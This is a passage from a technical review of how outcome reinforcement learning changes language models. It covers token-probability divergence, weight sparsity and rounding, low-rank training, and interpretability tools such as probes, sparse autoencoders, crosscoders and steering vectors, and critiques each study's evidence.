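In these experiments, outcome RL produced large gains only when the model had already learned the parts of a solution. In the word problems, short examples about schools were enough for RL to produce these gains because the model had learned long solutions about zoos. In the grammar, RL did not produce large gains even though the model knew the rules, because pretraining had rarely shown them in sequence. These results are compatible if the model needs to have learned both the individual operations and how to use the result of one step in the next, though not necessarily on the same material.

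The practice problems also had to be hard enough that the model needed to learn something new, but easy enough that it sometimes solved them. The word-problem network gained nothing new on problems it had mastered and learned almost nothing from those far beyond its ability. In the grammar, 60% of the practice problems fitted within the token limit, so the network could earn rewards from the start. The practice also had to include combining operations, because rewards for single operations strengthened just those operations. This is one reason why a developer can't train only basic skills and expect complex reasoning to follow.

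Zhang, Neubig and Yue think these conditions explain why Yue and colleagues found only sharpening while studies of artificial tasks found more. In their view, pretraining already covered ordinary mathematics and programming well, which left RL little to add. This may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model failed to solve nearly a third of the test problems within 256 attempts, yet it solved even fewer within that limit after RL. The training problems may have been too easy or too hard to teach it anything new, or RL may have strengthened wrong answers, as it did in chess.

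### From small worlds to language models

The grammar result refutes the strongest form of the sharpening claim, that outcome RL can never make a model solve problems that were practically out of its reach. The pretrained network failed tens of thousands of times on the hardest levels, its training data contained no shortcuts, and a program verified the shortcuts it learned. The result doesn't show that RL often does this in language models.

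In all of these tasks, the new solutions were longer, shorter or differently ordered sequences of operations that the model already had. Much of school mathematics and programming can be solved this way. The poor results on unfamiliar skills and strategies suggest that outcome RL helps much less with problems that require an unfamiliar concept.

Numbers from the small worlds are even harder to transfer than the general conditions. In a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, and very few topics get that much. If RL needed 1% exposure to every setting, it would fail in almost all of them. Language models also learn about schools from stories and news reports as well as word problems, an advantage the small network lacked. The threshold for a real model could be far lower, but no experiment has measured it.

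The controlled studies also judge a network mainly by its output or by the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. After RL, the grammar network can turn "bae" into "a" in one step, but the output alone doesn't show what changed inside the network. RL may have reorganised how the network represents the rules, or made small changes that let the network use its existing representations more quickly.

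## How much of the network does reinforcement learning change?

Researchers have measured how outcome RL changes a language model's next-token probabilities, weights, and activations. The share of the model that changes ranges from a small fraction to nearly all of it, depending on which of these they measure and how.

### Most next-token probabilities barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by outcome RL. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of an unlikely token rise further in each update. The study measured how much the base and RL models' predictions differed at every token of the RL models' answers to AIME problems, given the same preceding text.

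Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v. It is 0 if the models agree completely and log 2, about 0.69, if they have no candidates in common. Suppose "so" and "but" are the only possible next words, and the base model gives "so" a probability of 90%. If RL lowers that to 80%, the divergence is about 0.01. At 50% it is about 0.10, and at 10% it is about 0.37.

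The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions. Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model.

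Some of this stability comes from the text itself. After "5 + 4 =", a competent base model already gives almost all the probability to "9", which leaves RL little to change. The base model was already confident at most of the positions with low divergence.

### Swapping tokens between the models

A few changed predictions could still account for most of the improvement. To test this, Meng and colleagues let the base model write an answer while they tracked the divergence. Whenever it passed a threshold, the RL model chose the next token, and then the base model continued. They also did the reverse, letting the base model choose tokens in answers that the RL model was writing. The table shows their results on AIME 2024, and counts a swap only if it actually changed the token:

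| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing just 13 tokens per answer with SimpleRL's choices raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from about 5% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own accuracy. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more replacements, so it didn't depend on a single token. The base model's replacements mostly looked reasonable to a reader but still led to more wrong answers.

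This is good evidence that outcome RL improves accuracy through a small share of choices, and it agrees with results from the hybrid that Zhang, Lu and colleagues built from a smaller Qwen model. But the RL model had to process the whole answer to determine where to swap tokens, so the base model received more help than the number of swaps suggests. The test also compares only outputs, so it can't show how much changed inside the network.

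Meng and colleagues also tried to use the finding in training. Giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot raised a Qwen model's average accuracy on three competition tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. But giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities had changed little raised it to 44.9%, so this experiment doesn't show that training should focus on the tokens whose probabilities change most.

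### Counting the weights that change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public models before and after training. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6–15% unchanged. The study counts some methods without outcome rewards as RL, such as DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But R1-Zero, which was trained with outcome rewards, also kept 86% of its base model's weights unchanged.

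RL can still change many weights. In a DeepSeekMath model with 7 billion weights, it changed 31.5% of them, or about 2.2 billion. These were spread across nearly all of the network's weight matrices rather than confined to a few layers.

The changes had nearly full rank, meaning they affected almost as many independent directions as each matrix allows. Changing more weights doesn't necessarily produce a change of higher rank. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, adding the same nonzero number to all million entries is a change of rank 1, while adding it to only the 1,000 diagonal entries is a change of rank 1,000, the maximum.

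Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the start, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. Trained with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps, this model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. The other weights therefore seem unnecessary for the improvement. But the researchers needed a full training run to find out which weights to update, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have chosen them in advance.

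Sparse changes aren't unique to RL. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own correct answers, 91% of its weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. They conclude that sparse changes come mainly from training on answers the model was already likely to produce, since those require only small adjustments. If so, the difference between RL and SFT comes largely from whether the model generated the training answers itself.

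### What rounding hides

A stored weight can look unchanged because rounding erased the change. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calculates that an update of 0.00001 can't alter any bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.004.

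RL programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights so that these updates aren't lost. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small updates accumulate in this copy until their total is large enough to change the 16-bit version. A weight near 0.02 that moves by 0.000001 at each step needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changes.

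The number of changed weights therefore depends on the format used to store them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared successive copies of a Qwen model during RL. About 2.4% of the weights differed in a more finely spaced 16-bit format, but only 0.07% differed in an 8-bit format. Far more differed in a 32-bit format.

Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that rule, a weight could double from 0.000005 to 0.00001 without counting as changed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *The Path Not Taken* with a test that adjusts for the size of each weight, and found that RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but some RL runs changed most of the network. ProRL, the model trained for longer than usual, kept 38% of its starting weights unchanged,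 while three other RL runs from the same starting model kept 46–54%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that more weights change as RL continues.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in 32 bits made the sparsity mostly disappear, although the models performed no better. RL therefore moves many weights by amounts too small to show up in 16 bits, so the claim that it leaves most weights untouched is not literally true.

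Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because steady small updates would add up in the 32-bit copy and eventually become visible. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In the layer they examined, this ratio averaged about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

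The pretrained network therefore seems to influence which weights RL changes. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and Zhu and colleagues found that RL mostly left the weights behind the strongest directions unchanged, whereas SFT changed them. Performance got much worse when they restricted RL to those weights, while training closely followed the ordinary run when they restricted it to small weights outside that group. But changes to small weights are also the most likely to survive rounding, which may explain part of the overlap between runs.

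### Training very few weights

If outcome RL needs only small adjustments, a developer should be able to freeze the network and train a small addition to it. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest version trains 8,192 numbers (two lists of 4,096) instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.05%.

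Zhu and colleagues cite a report in which John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines Lab found that even this rank-1 version can match ordinary training in RL. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes related work by Sinii and colleagues, who guided base models with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a layer's activations. Sinii and colleagues found that the improvements from RL were distributed across the whole network instead of depending on a few layers.

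This is consistent with the finding that ordinary RL makes changes of nearly full rank, because rank counts every direction in which a matrix has changed, however slightly. The survey cites work by Cai and colleagues in which the strongest directions of the weight change accounted for almost all of the improvement in reasoning. The remaining directions could raise the rank without improving accuracy much.

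Small additions can also hold more information than the reward provides. By the earlier estimate, R1-Zero's correctness checks provided at most 5.3 million bits. A network with 200 matrices of the size above would have about 1.6 million trainable numbers in its rank-1 additions. At 16 bits each, they could store about 26 million bits, roughly five times as much.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can work without large weight changes. They don't show that the base model already had every skill it displays afterwards, because a small addition can make a large network combine its existing operations in a new way.

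### More active connections

Researchers can also measure what the network does while it answers. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated a network as a graph. Its nodes are the blocks within each layer, and its connections carry one block's output to later blocks. They estimated how much the loss would change if they removed each connection:

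$$I(O,H)\approx-\langle\nabla_H L,\,O\rangle$$

Here O is the earlier block's output, H is the input it contributes to, and ∇_H L describes how the loss L responds to small changes in H. Zhang and colleagues call the average size of these estimates "activation intensity", although it measures the influence of connections more than the strength of their signals.

They compared three 7-billion-weight SFT models with versions trained further by RL. On the MATH problems, intensity rose by 7%, 13% and 24% when measured over the longest stretch of each answer they could analyse. Influence was also spread more evenly, with kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate, falling by 23% to 38%. The estimates also became more varied. A fourth model, trained with DPO, showed no consistent rise in intensity.

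Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL makes a model try more solutions, which activates little-used connections. The results fit this explanation, but there are others. The comparison started from SFT models, so RL may have restored connections that SFT had weakened. The loss also depended on the model's confidence in its own answer, which RL tends to change. One of the three RL models received rewards for individual steps, so it isn't an example of outcome RL. The study covers only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, so it can't show what changed when a model solved a problem it had failed before RL.

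### Effective rank

Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations use. They recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of 15,000 pieces of web text and calculated how the variation among them was divided between independent directions. If direction i accounts for a share p_i of the variation, the effective rank is

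$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose the activations vary in four directions. If each accounts for 25% of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. If all the variation is in one direction, it is 1. Ordinary rank would be 4 in the first two cases because it counts every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it.

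During pretraining, effective rank first collapsed, then rose and later fell again. As it rose, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the later fall.

Li and colleagues then followed an 8-billion-weight Llama model through further training with SFT, DPO and outcome RL. Effective rank rose during the first two stages, then fell steadily during RL. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had before RL when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. The fall in effective rank therefore coincided with less varied answers, as would be expected from sharpening. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are mainly correlational, and this part of the study followed only one series of models.

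A lower effective rank doesn't necessarily mean better-organised representations, because a network could use few directions but mix unrelated things in each. Directions with little variation can also matter. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in a 1-billion-weight Pythia model, its accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. Removing the strongest directions instead had little effect.

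The contraction is also compatible with the finding of more varied connections. Li and colleagues measured the final activations on web pages, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of connections during mathematics problems. More connections could contribute to an answer while the final activations vary in fewer directions. We can't tell from either measure whether a network now has one general mechanism for addition or several separate ones.

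### The layers that matter for mathematics

A common way to test whether outcome RL shifts reasoning to different layers is to disable layers one at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, Nepal and colleagues found that the layers most important for mathematics after pretraining largely remain so through later training.

The survey also describes research on effective depth, which is roughly the number of layers a model actually uses. Reasoning models used about as much depth as their base models, which suggests that their gains come from writing more steps rather than from more computation before each token. If that holds generally, outcome RL does little to extend latent reasoning. But a layer that is essential both before and after RL can compute something different afterward, so stable layer importance doesn't prove that the mechanism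 is unchanged.

### How small changes produce large gains

The results broadly indicate that outcome RL adjusts a pretrained network instead of rebuilding it. Estimates of how widely the adjustments spread differ, mostly because they measure different things. Small adjustments can still have large effects because a long solution depends on many choices.

If RL raises the chance of a correct choice at each of ten points from 60% to 95%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6% to 60%, even if the rest of the text stays the same.

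The weights don't have to change much to produce this shift. A model gives each candidate token a score, and the gap between two scores determines their relative probabilities. Going from 60% to 95% means widening the gap by about 2.5. If a score is the sum of 4,096 activations of size 1, each multiplied by a weight, then changing every weight by 0.0006 in the right direction is enough. For a weight of 0.02, that is a 3% change. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.04. Training has a larger effect because it coordinates the changes, and changes in different layers can add to one another.

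The effect of a small change also depends on what the network has already learned, as the two skull networks showed. Small updates can improve reasoning a lot, which is therefore some evidence that pretraining had already built useful parts. This evidence doesn't settle whether RL only makes the model use those parts more often or also connects them in new ways.

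## Does reinforcement learning create new features for reasoning, or reuse old ones?

We can't tell from the size of a weight change whether RL connected a network's existing parts in new ways. Researchers therefore compare the network's features before and after training. A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one recognisable property or behaviour. If the fourth proposition is right and outcome RL improves the representations of reasoning, they should find features that the base model lacked, or old features that now carry better information.

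### Four tools

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read a property off a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model holds the subtotal 5 while it solves the farm sum. They record the activations h for many sums, some with a subtotal of 5 and some without, and look for the weights w and offset b that make

$$P(\text{subtotal is }5)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

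fit the records best, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Papers often report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the property above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A high score from a linear probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that when the score is low, the information may be missing or in a form that the probe can't read.

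A model can have information that it often fails to use. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B lists that paired names with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. The fully pretrained model answered 32% of the questions correctly. A probe could often read the right task from the activations even when the model named the wrong one. Pushing the activations towards the task that the probe had read raised accuracy to 75% without changing the weights. The same push slightly lowered accuracy in a copy of the model saved early in pretraining.

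That push adds a steering vector to the activations. One simple recipe for such a vector subtracts two averages:

$$v=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{behaviour})-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{all text}),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength. Steering shows whether a direction can affect what the model writes, which a probe can't show.

For both of these tools, the researcher has to decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of features from the activations themselves. In a common version,

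$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. With a dictionary of 12,288 features and k = 32, the autoencoder reconstructs each set of activations from only 32 features. Researchers name a feature by reading the text on which it is most active.

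Two separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 2,026 in one is unrelated to feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder solves this by encoding the activations of two or three models into one shared list of features, with a separate dictionary for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's entry has a size of 3 in the trained model's dictionary and 1 in the base model's, the trained model's share is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. A share near 50% means both models have the feature, and a share near 100% means training added it.

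### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a paper at the ICML 2026 conference, compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of them, the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) series, had gone through RL alone. Another four learned by SFT on R1's solutions, and QwQ-32B went through SFT and then RL. The researchers tried to rebuild each reasoning model out of a few behaviours, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and a rule for when to use each one:

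1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its chains of thought and trained a very small autoencoder on the averages. The versions they selected had 5 to 15 features. Each feature grouped sentences that did similar work, and a language model gave the group a name.
2. They ran the same chains through the base model and found the places where the two models preferred different next tokens. For each behaviour, they optimised a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token.
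3. They let the base model write its own answers. Whenever the reasoning model disagreed about the next token, the autoencoder selected a behaviour and the matching vector steered the base model.

They scored this hybrid by the share of the gap that it closed:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and ORZ-32B 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap between the other two. The table gives the percentage recovered for all nine pairs. The last column covers another 1,000 problems from the same collection as MATH-500.

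| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | More MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | SFT | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | SFT | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
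| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The RL-trained models average 76%, while the four models trained by SFT alone average about 8%. The paper gives 11% for SFT, which matches the table only if the average includes QwQ-32B. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, whereas SFT on a stronger model's solutions teaches new ones.

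Their controls make it unlikely that the steering works merely by disturbing the model. In the two RL pairs they tested further, random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the base model. Vectors for randomly chosen behaviours recovered 20–28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. The features were also fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one autoencoder five times, about 93% of its features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in other researchers' tests of large autoencoders.

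However, the reasoning model in this experiment reads the whole answer as the hybrid writes it, and its disagreements determine where the steering happens. To decide when to steer, for example by noticing that step 12 needs checking, it may have to do most of the work of solving the problem. Meng and colleagues' experiment with swapped tokens had the same weakness. The steering vectors in the hybrid experiment were also optimised to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so they show that the base model can be pushed into a behaviour, but not that it has the behaviour ready for use.

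For the two larger RL models, about half of the gain on the harder problems remained unexplained. Some of the recovered gain may not reflect better reasoning. The base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5% on GSM8K, lower than the base models with 7 billion (71.5%) and 14 billion (77.3%). It is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, so something else, such as how it presented or finished its answers, probably lowered its score, and steering could have fixed that. Low recovery after SFT is also ambiguous, because Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors for those models.

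### A direction that only the trained model acts on

The hybrid recovered almost nothing for the pair built on Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same pair, suggests why. It examined backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait".

They computed two steering vectors from activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning model backtracked, one from that model's activations and one from the base model's as it read the same text. The vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). Either vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model.

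The vector from the base model didn't directly raise the scores of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that precedes backtracking. The base model already represented this, but only the trained model responded to it by backtracking. Training therefore reused an old feature and gave it a new effect. A study that only counted features would miss this change.

This evidence comes from one model and concerns SFT, since the reasoning model learned from R1's solutions. Ward and colleagues also found that the direction was active throughout the text, including where no backtracking followed, so it can only be one part of the mechanism. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the vector had a much stronger effect.

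### The same problems, taught in two ways

Comparing ORZ with R1's distilled models mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of different training data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) partly separated these effects by training two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version of each model with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

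In their crosscoders, each trained model shared most of its features with its base model. After SFT, many features had a share above 80%, and some were almost exclusive to the trained model. Others belonged almost entirely to the base model, which suggests that SFT had discarded them. After RL, few features were at either extreme. A single crosscoder covering all three models gave the same result, as did repeating the analysis with a Llama model.

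The 50 features most distinctive of the SFT model were largely in place early in training, while the RL model's top 50 changed almost completely from one saved copy to the next and settled only near the end.

These results fit the view that RL mostly changes the strength of shared features. Although the SFT and RL runs used the same model and data, the learning rate was 50 times as high in the SFT runs. Zhu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate removes much of the sparsity of RL's weight changes, so part of the difference between the features may come from the size of the updates. Shi and colleagues also examined only the middle layer of each network, so their analysis would miss changes near the output.

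To find out what the features do, they collected questions from five general tests that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They kept only the features that were more active in the RL model on these questions in all five tests, which left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14–46% of the questions, depending on the test. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5–56% of the answers.

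It is hard to tell whether the second result shows a transfer of ability, because the base model had got every one of the chosen questions wrong, so any disturbance could raise its score but not lower it. A model guessing at random would get 25% of four-option questions right. On LogiQA, a four-option logic test that played no part in choosing the features, the gains were 23% and 24%. On PIQA, which offers two options, random guessing would correct 50% of the answers, and the gains were 28% and 33%. Only a few results, such as the 56% on four-option science questions, are clearly too high for guessing to explain. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features, and they don't give the effect on questions that the base model had answered correctly.

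### A score at chance level

The benchmark scores are also evidence about what these features could be. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last five tests use multiple-choice questions about elementary science, everyday knowledge, medicine and school science.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, SFT | Qwen3-4B, RL | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
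| MATH-500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 23.6 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| HeadQA | 31.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| SciQ | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0 | 34.4 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |

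The largest gain outside mathematics is on CommonsenseQA, where RL took Qwen3-4B from 20.1% to 50.5%. Its questions have five options, so guessing scores 20%. A model that answers 78.5% of SciQ's science questions correctly should also know something about everyday life, so it seems more likely that the base model failed to indicate its choice in the way the test required, and that practice at giving a final answer partly fixed this.

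The larger model's scores support this reading. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%, and after the same RL it scored 76.1%. If practice in mathematics had improved reasoning about everyday situations, this model would probably have improved too, although it had less room to do so. The fall to 30.1% after SFT could be because the model lost the answer format rather than its common sense.

CommonsenseQA accounts for about 30 of the 49 points that Qwen3-4B gained in total across the five general tests. Without it, the average gain falls from 9.9 to 4.7 points. The explanation is still inferred from the scores, and confirming it would require scoring the same models in several answer formats. If it is right, some of the 50 features that Shi and colleagues describe as controlling generalisation may help the model choose an option in the expected way.

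### Formatting first, arithmetic later

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly separated answer format from correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics for 600 steps of GRPO and saved 13 copies, including the starting model. They then trained a single autoencoder, rather than a crosscoder, on the activations of all 13 copies and kept it fixed, so each feature corresponded to the same direction throughout training.

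Only about ten features changed much. Some became more active, and these responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. The features that became less active responded to connecting phrases and to the things and units in the problem, which would include the chickens in the farm sum. The largest change was more than four times as big near the output as in the middle of the network, which is a reason for caution about the middle-layer crosscoders.

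The reward required a correct number inside a prescribed marker. The researchers therefore counted answers that met both conditions, answers that were correct in any format, and answers that used the marker at all. They also steered the original model with the features that RL had strengthened:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
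| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The model's score on the rewarded measure rose from 5% to 17.5%. When format was ignored, its score rose by about three points, well within the margin of error. In one example, both versions reached the answer 7, but only the RL version put it inside the marker. Steering reproduced nearly all of this change. The paper's abstract says steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but by the strict measure in the table it recovers more than 100%.

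The model improved at mathematics with much longer training. After 2,000 more steps, it got 40.8% of the problems right in any format, up from 30.0% before RL. About 86% of the feature strengthening had happened in the first 50 steps of the original run, when formatting features dominated, whereas reasoning improved slowly. Researchers who run only a short experiment could therefore easily conclude that RL teaches nothing but formatting.

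Du and colleagues also identified a set of arithmetic features, chosen partly because they were active in the base model's rare correct answers. Disabling them in the RL model cut its accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Disabling a comparable set of formatting features barely changed accuracy. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model raised its accuracy by only six points, compared with about 34 points from RL.

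The difference may arise because the activity of these features faded as the base model wrote its answer but continued in the RL model. RL seems to have changed how long the network could sustain the computation behind these existing features. Adding a fixed vector can't reproduce that change if the right level of activity depends on what the model has just written. This is one of the more specific accounts of how RL could improve reasoning without creating a feature, though the researchers showed the effects of disabling the features only in models with 1.5 billion weights.

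The autoencoder results can't rule out new features. The autoencoder left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and much could have changed outside its dictionary. Autoencoders of different designs found only loosely similar features. The main measurements came from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so they could miss a feature that appears only during a long solution. Du and colleagues describe a planned artificial test in which they would know the new features in advance, but report no results from it.

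### Better play without better strategy?

Tic-tac-toe allows a more complete search for what a model might have learned, because the game has only 5,478 legal positions and a program can find the best moves in each. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to write some reasoning and then give a legal move or the best move. The trained models found the best move in 27–76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4–8% for the untrained models. Formatting explains little of this improvement, because the untrained models scored that low even when the researchers forced them into the required format.

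The researchers then trained probes on the activations before and after RL. Both times, the probes perfectly identified whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal. Probes for three other properties were imperfect before RL and did not improve. Their AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.856 for the first property and from 0.686 to 0.684 for the second, and stayed at 0.70 for the third. Probes for strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, also did no better after RL.

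RL did rearrange the middle layers. Before RL, the main direction of variation at layer 12 of the best model separated positions by whose turn it was, but afterward it mostly separated them by how far the game had progressed. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on facts stated in the prompt and didn't develop strategic concepts. Consistent with this, accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a drawing instead of describing it in words. The best model also chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time, even for boards it had trained on.

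But the link between the rearrangement and the better play is weak. Nagar and Tan tested it with activation patching, running the model on one board while replacing some of its activations with those from another. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect, and steering the middle layers along the direction that represents whose turn it is didn't change the move either. The network therefore did not determine its move in the rearranged layers, and the rearrangement may be a side effect of training.

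The models must also have learned something about good moves. In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model chose a best move 63.6% of the time, compared with an expected 39.2% for random legal play. The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning, so they would have missed any threat the model recognised only while writing.

### Probing the steps between question and answer

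A more direct way to test the fourth proposition is to probe the steps of a written solution as RL proceeds. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, did this with OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose developers published 13 copies saved during RL. They took grade-school problems that the model had solved correctly and planted an error in an early step, for example by adding 3 to one of the numbers. In the farm sum, "3 and 2 make 5" might become "6 and 2 make 8". The model then continued the solution, and they used a probe to try to detect the error from the activations at the next step that depended on it.

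The probe's score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 copies, a range smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. It should have risen if RL had given the model a clearer representation of correct and incorrect arithmetic. Scores for two other kinds of error were also flat. The probe was at chance at the network's input and did much better in the middle layers, so it was detecting something the network had computed.

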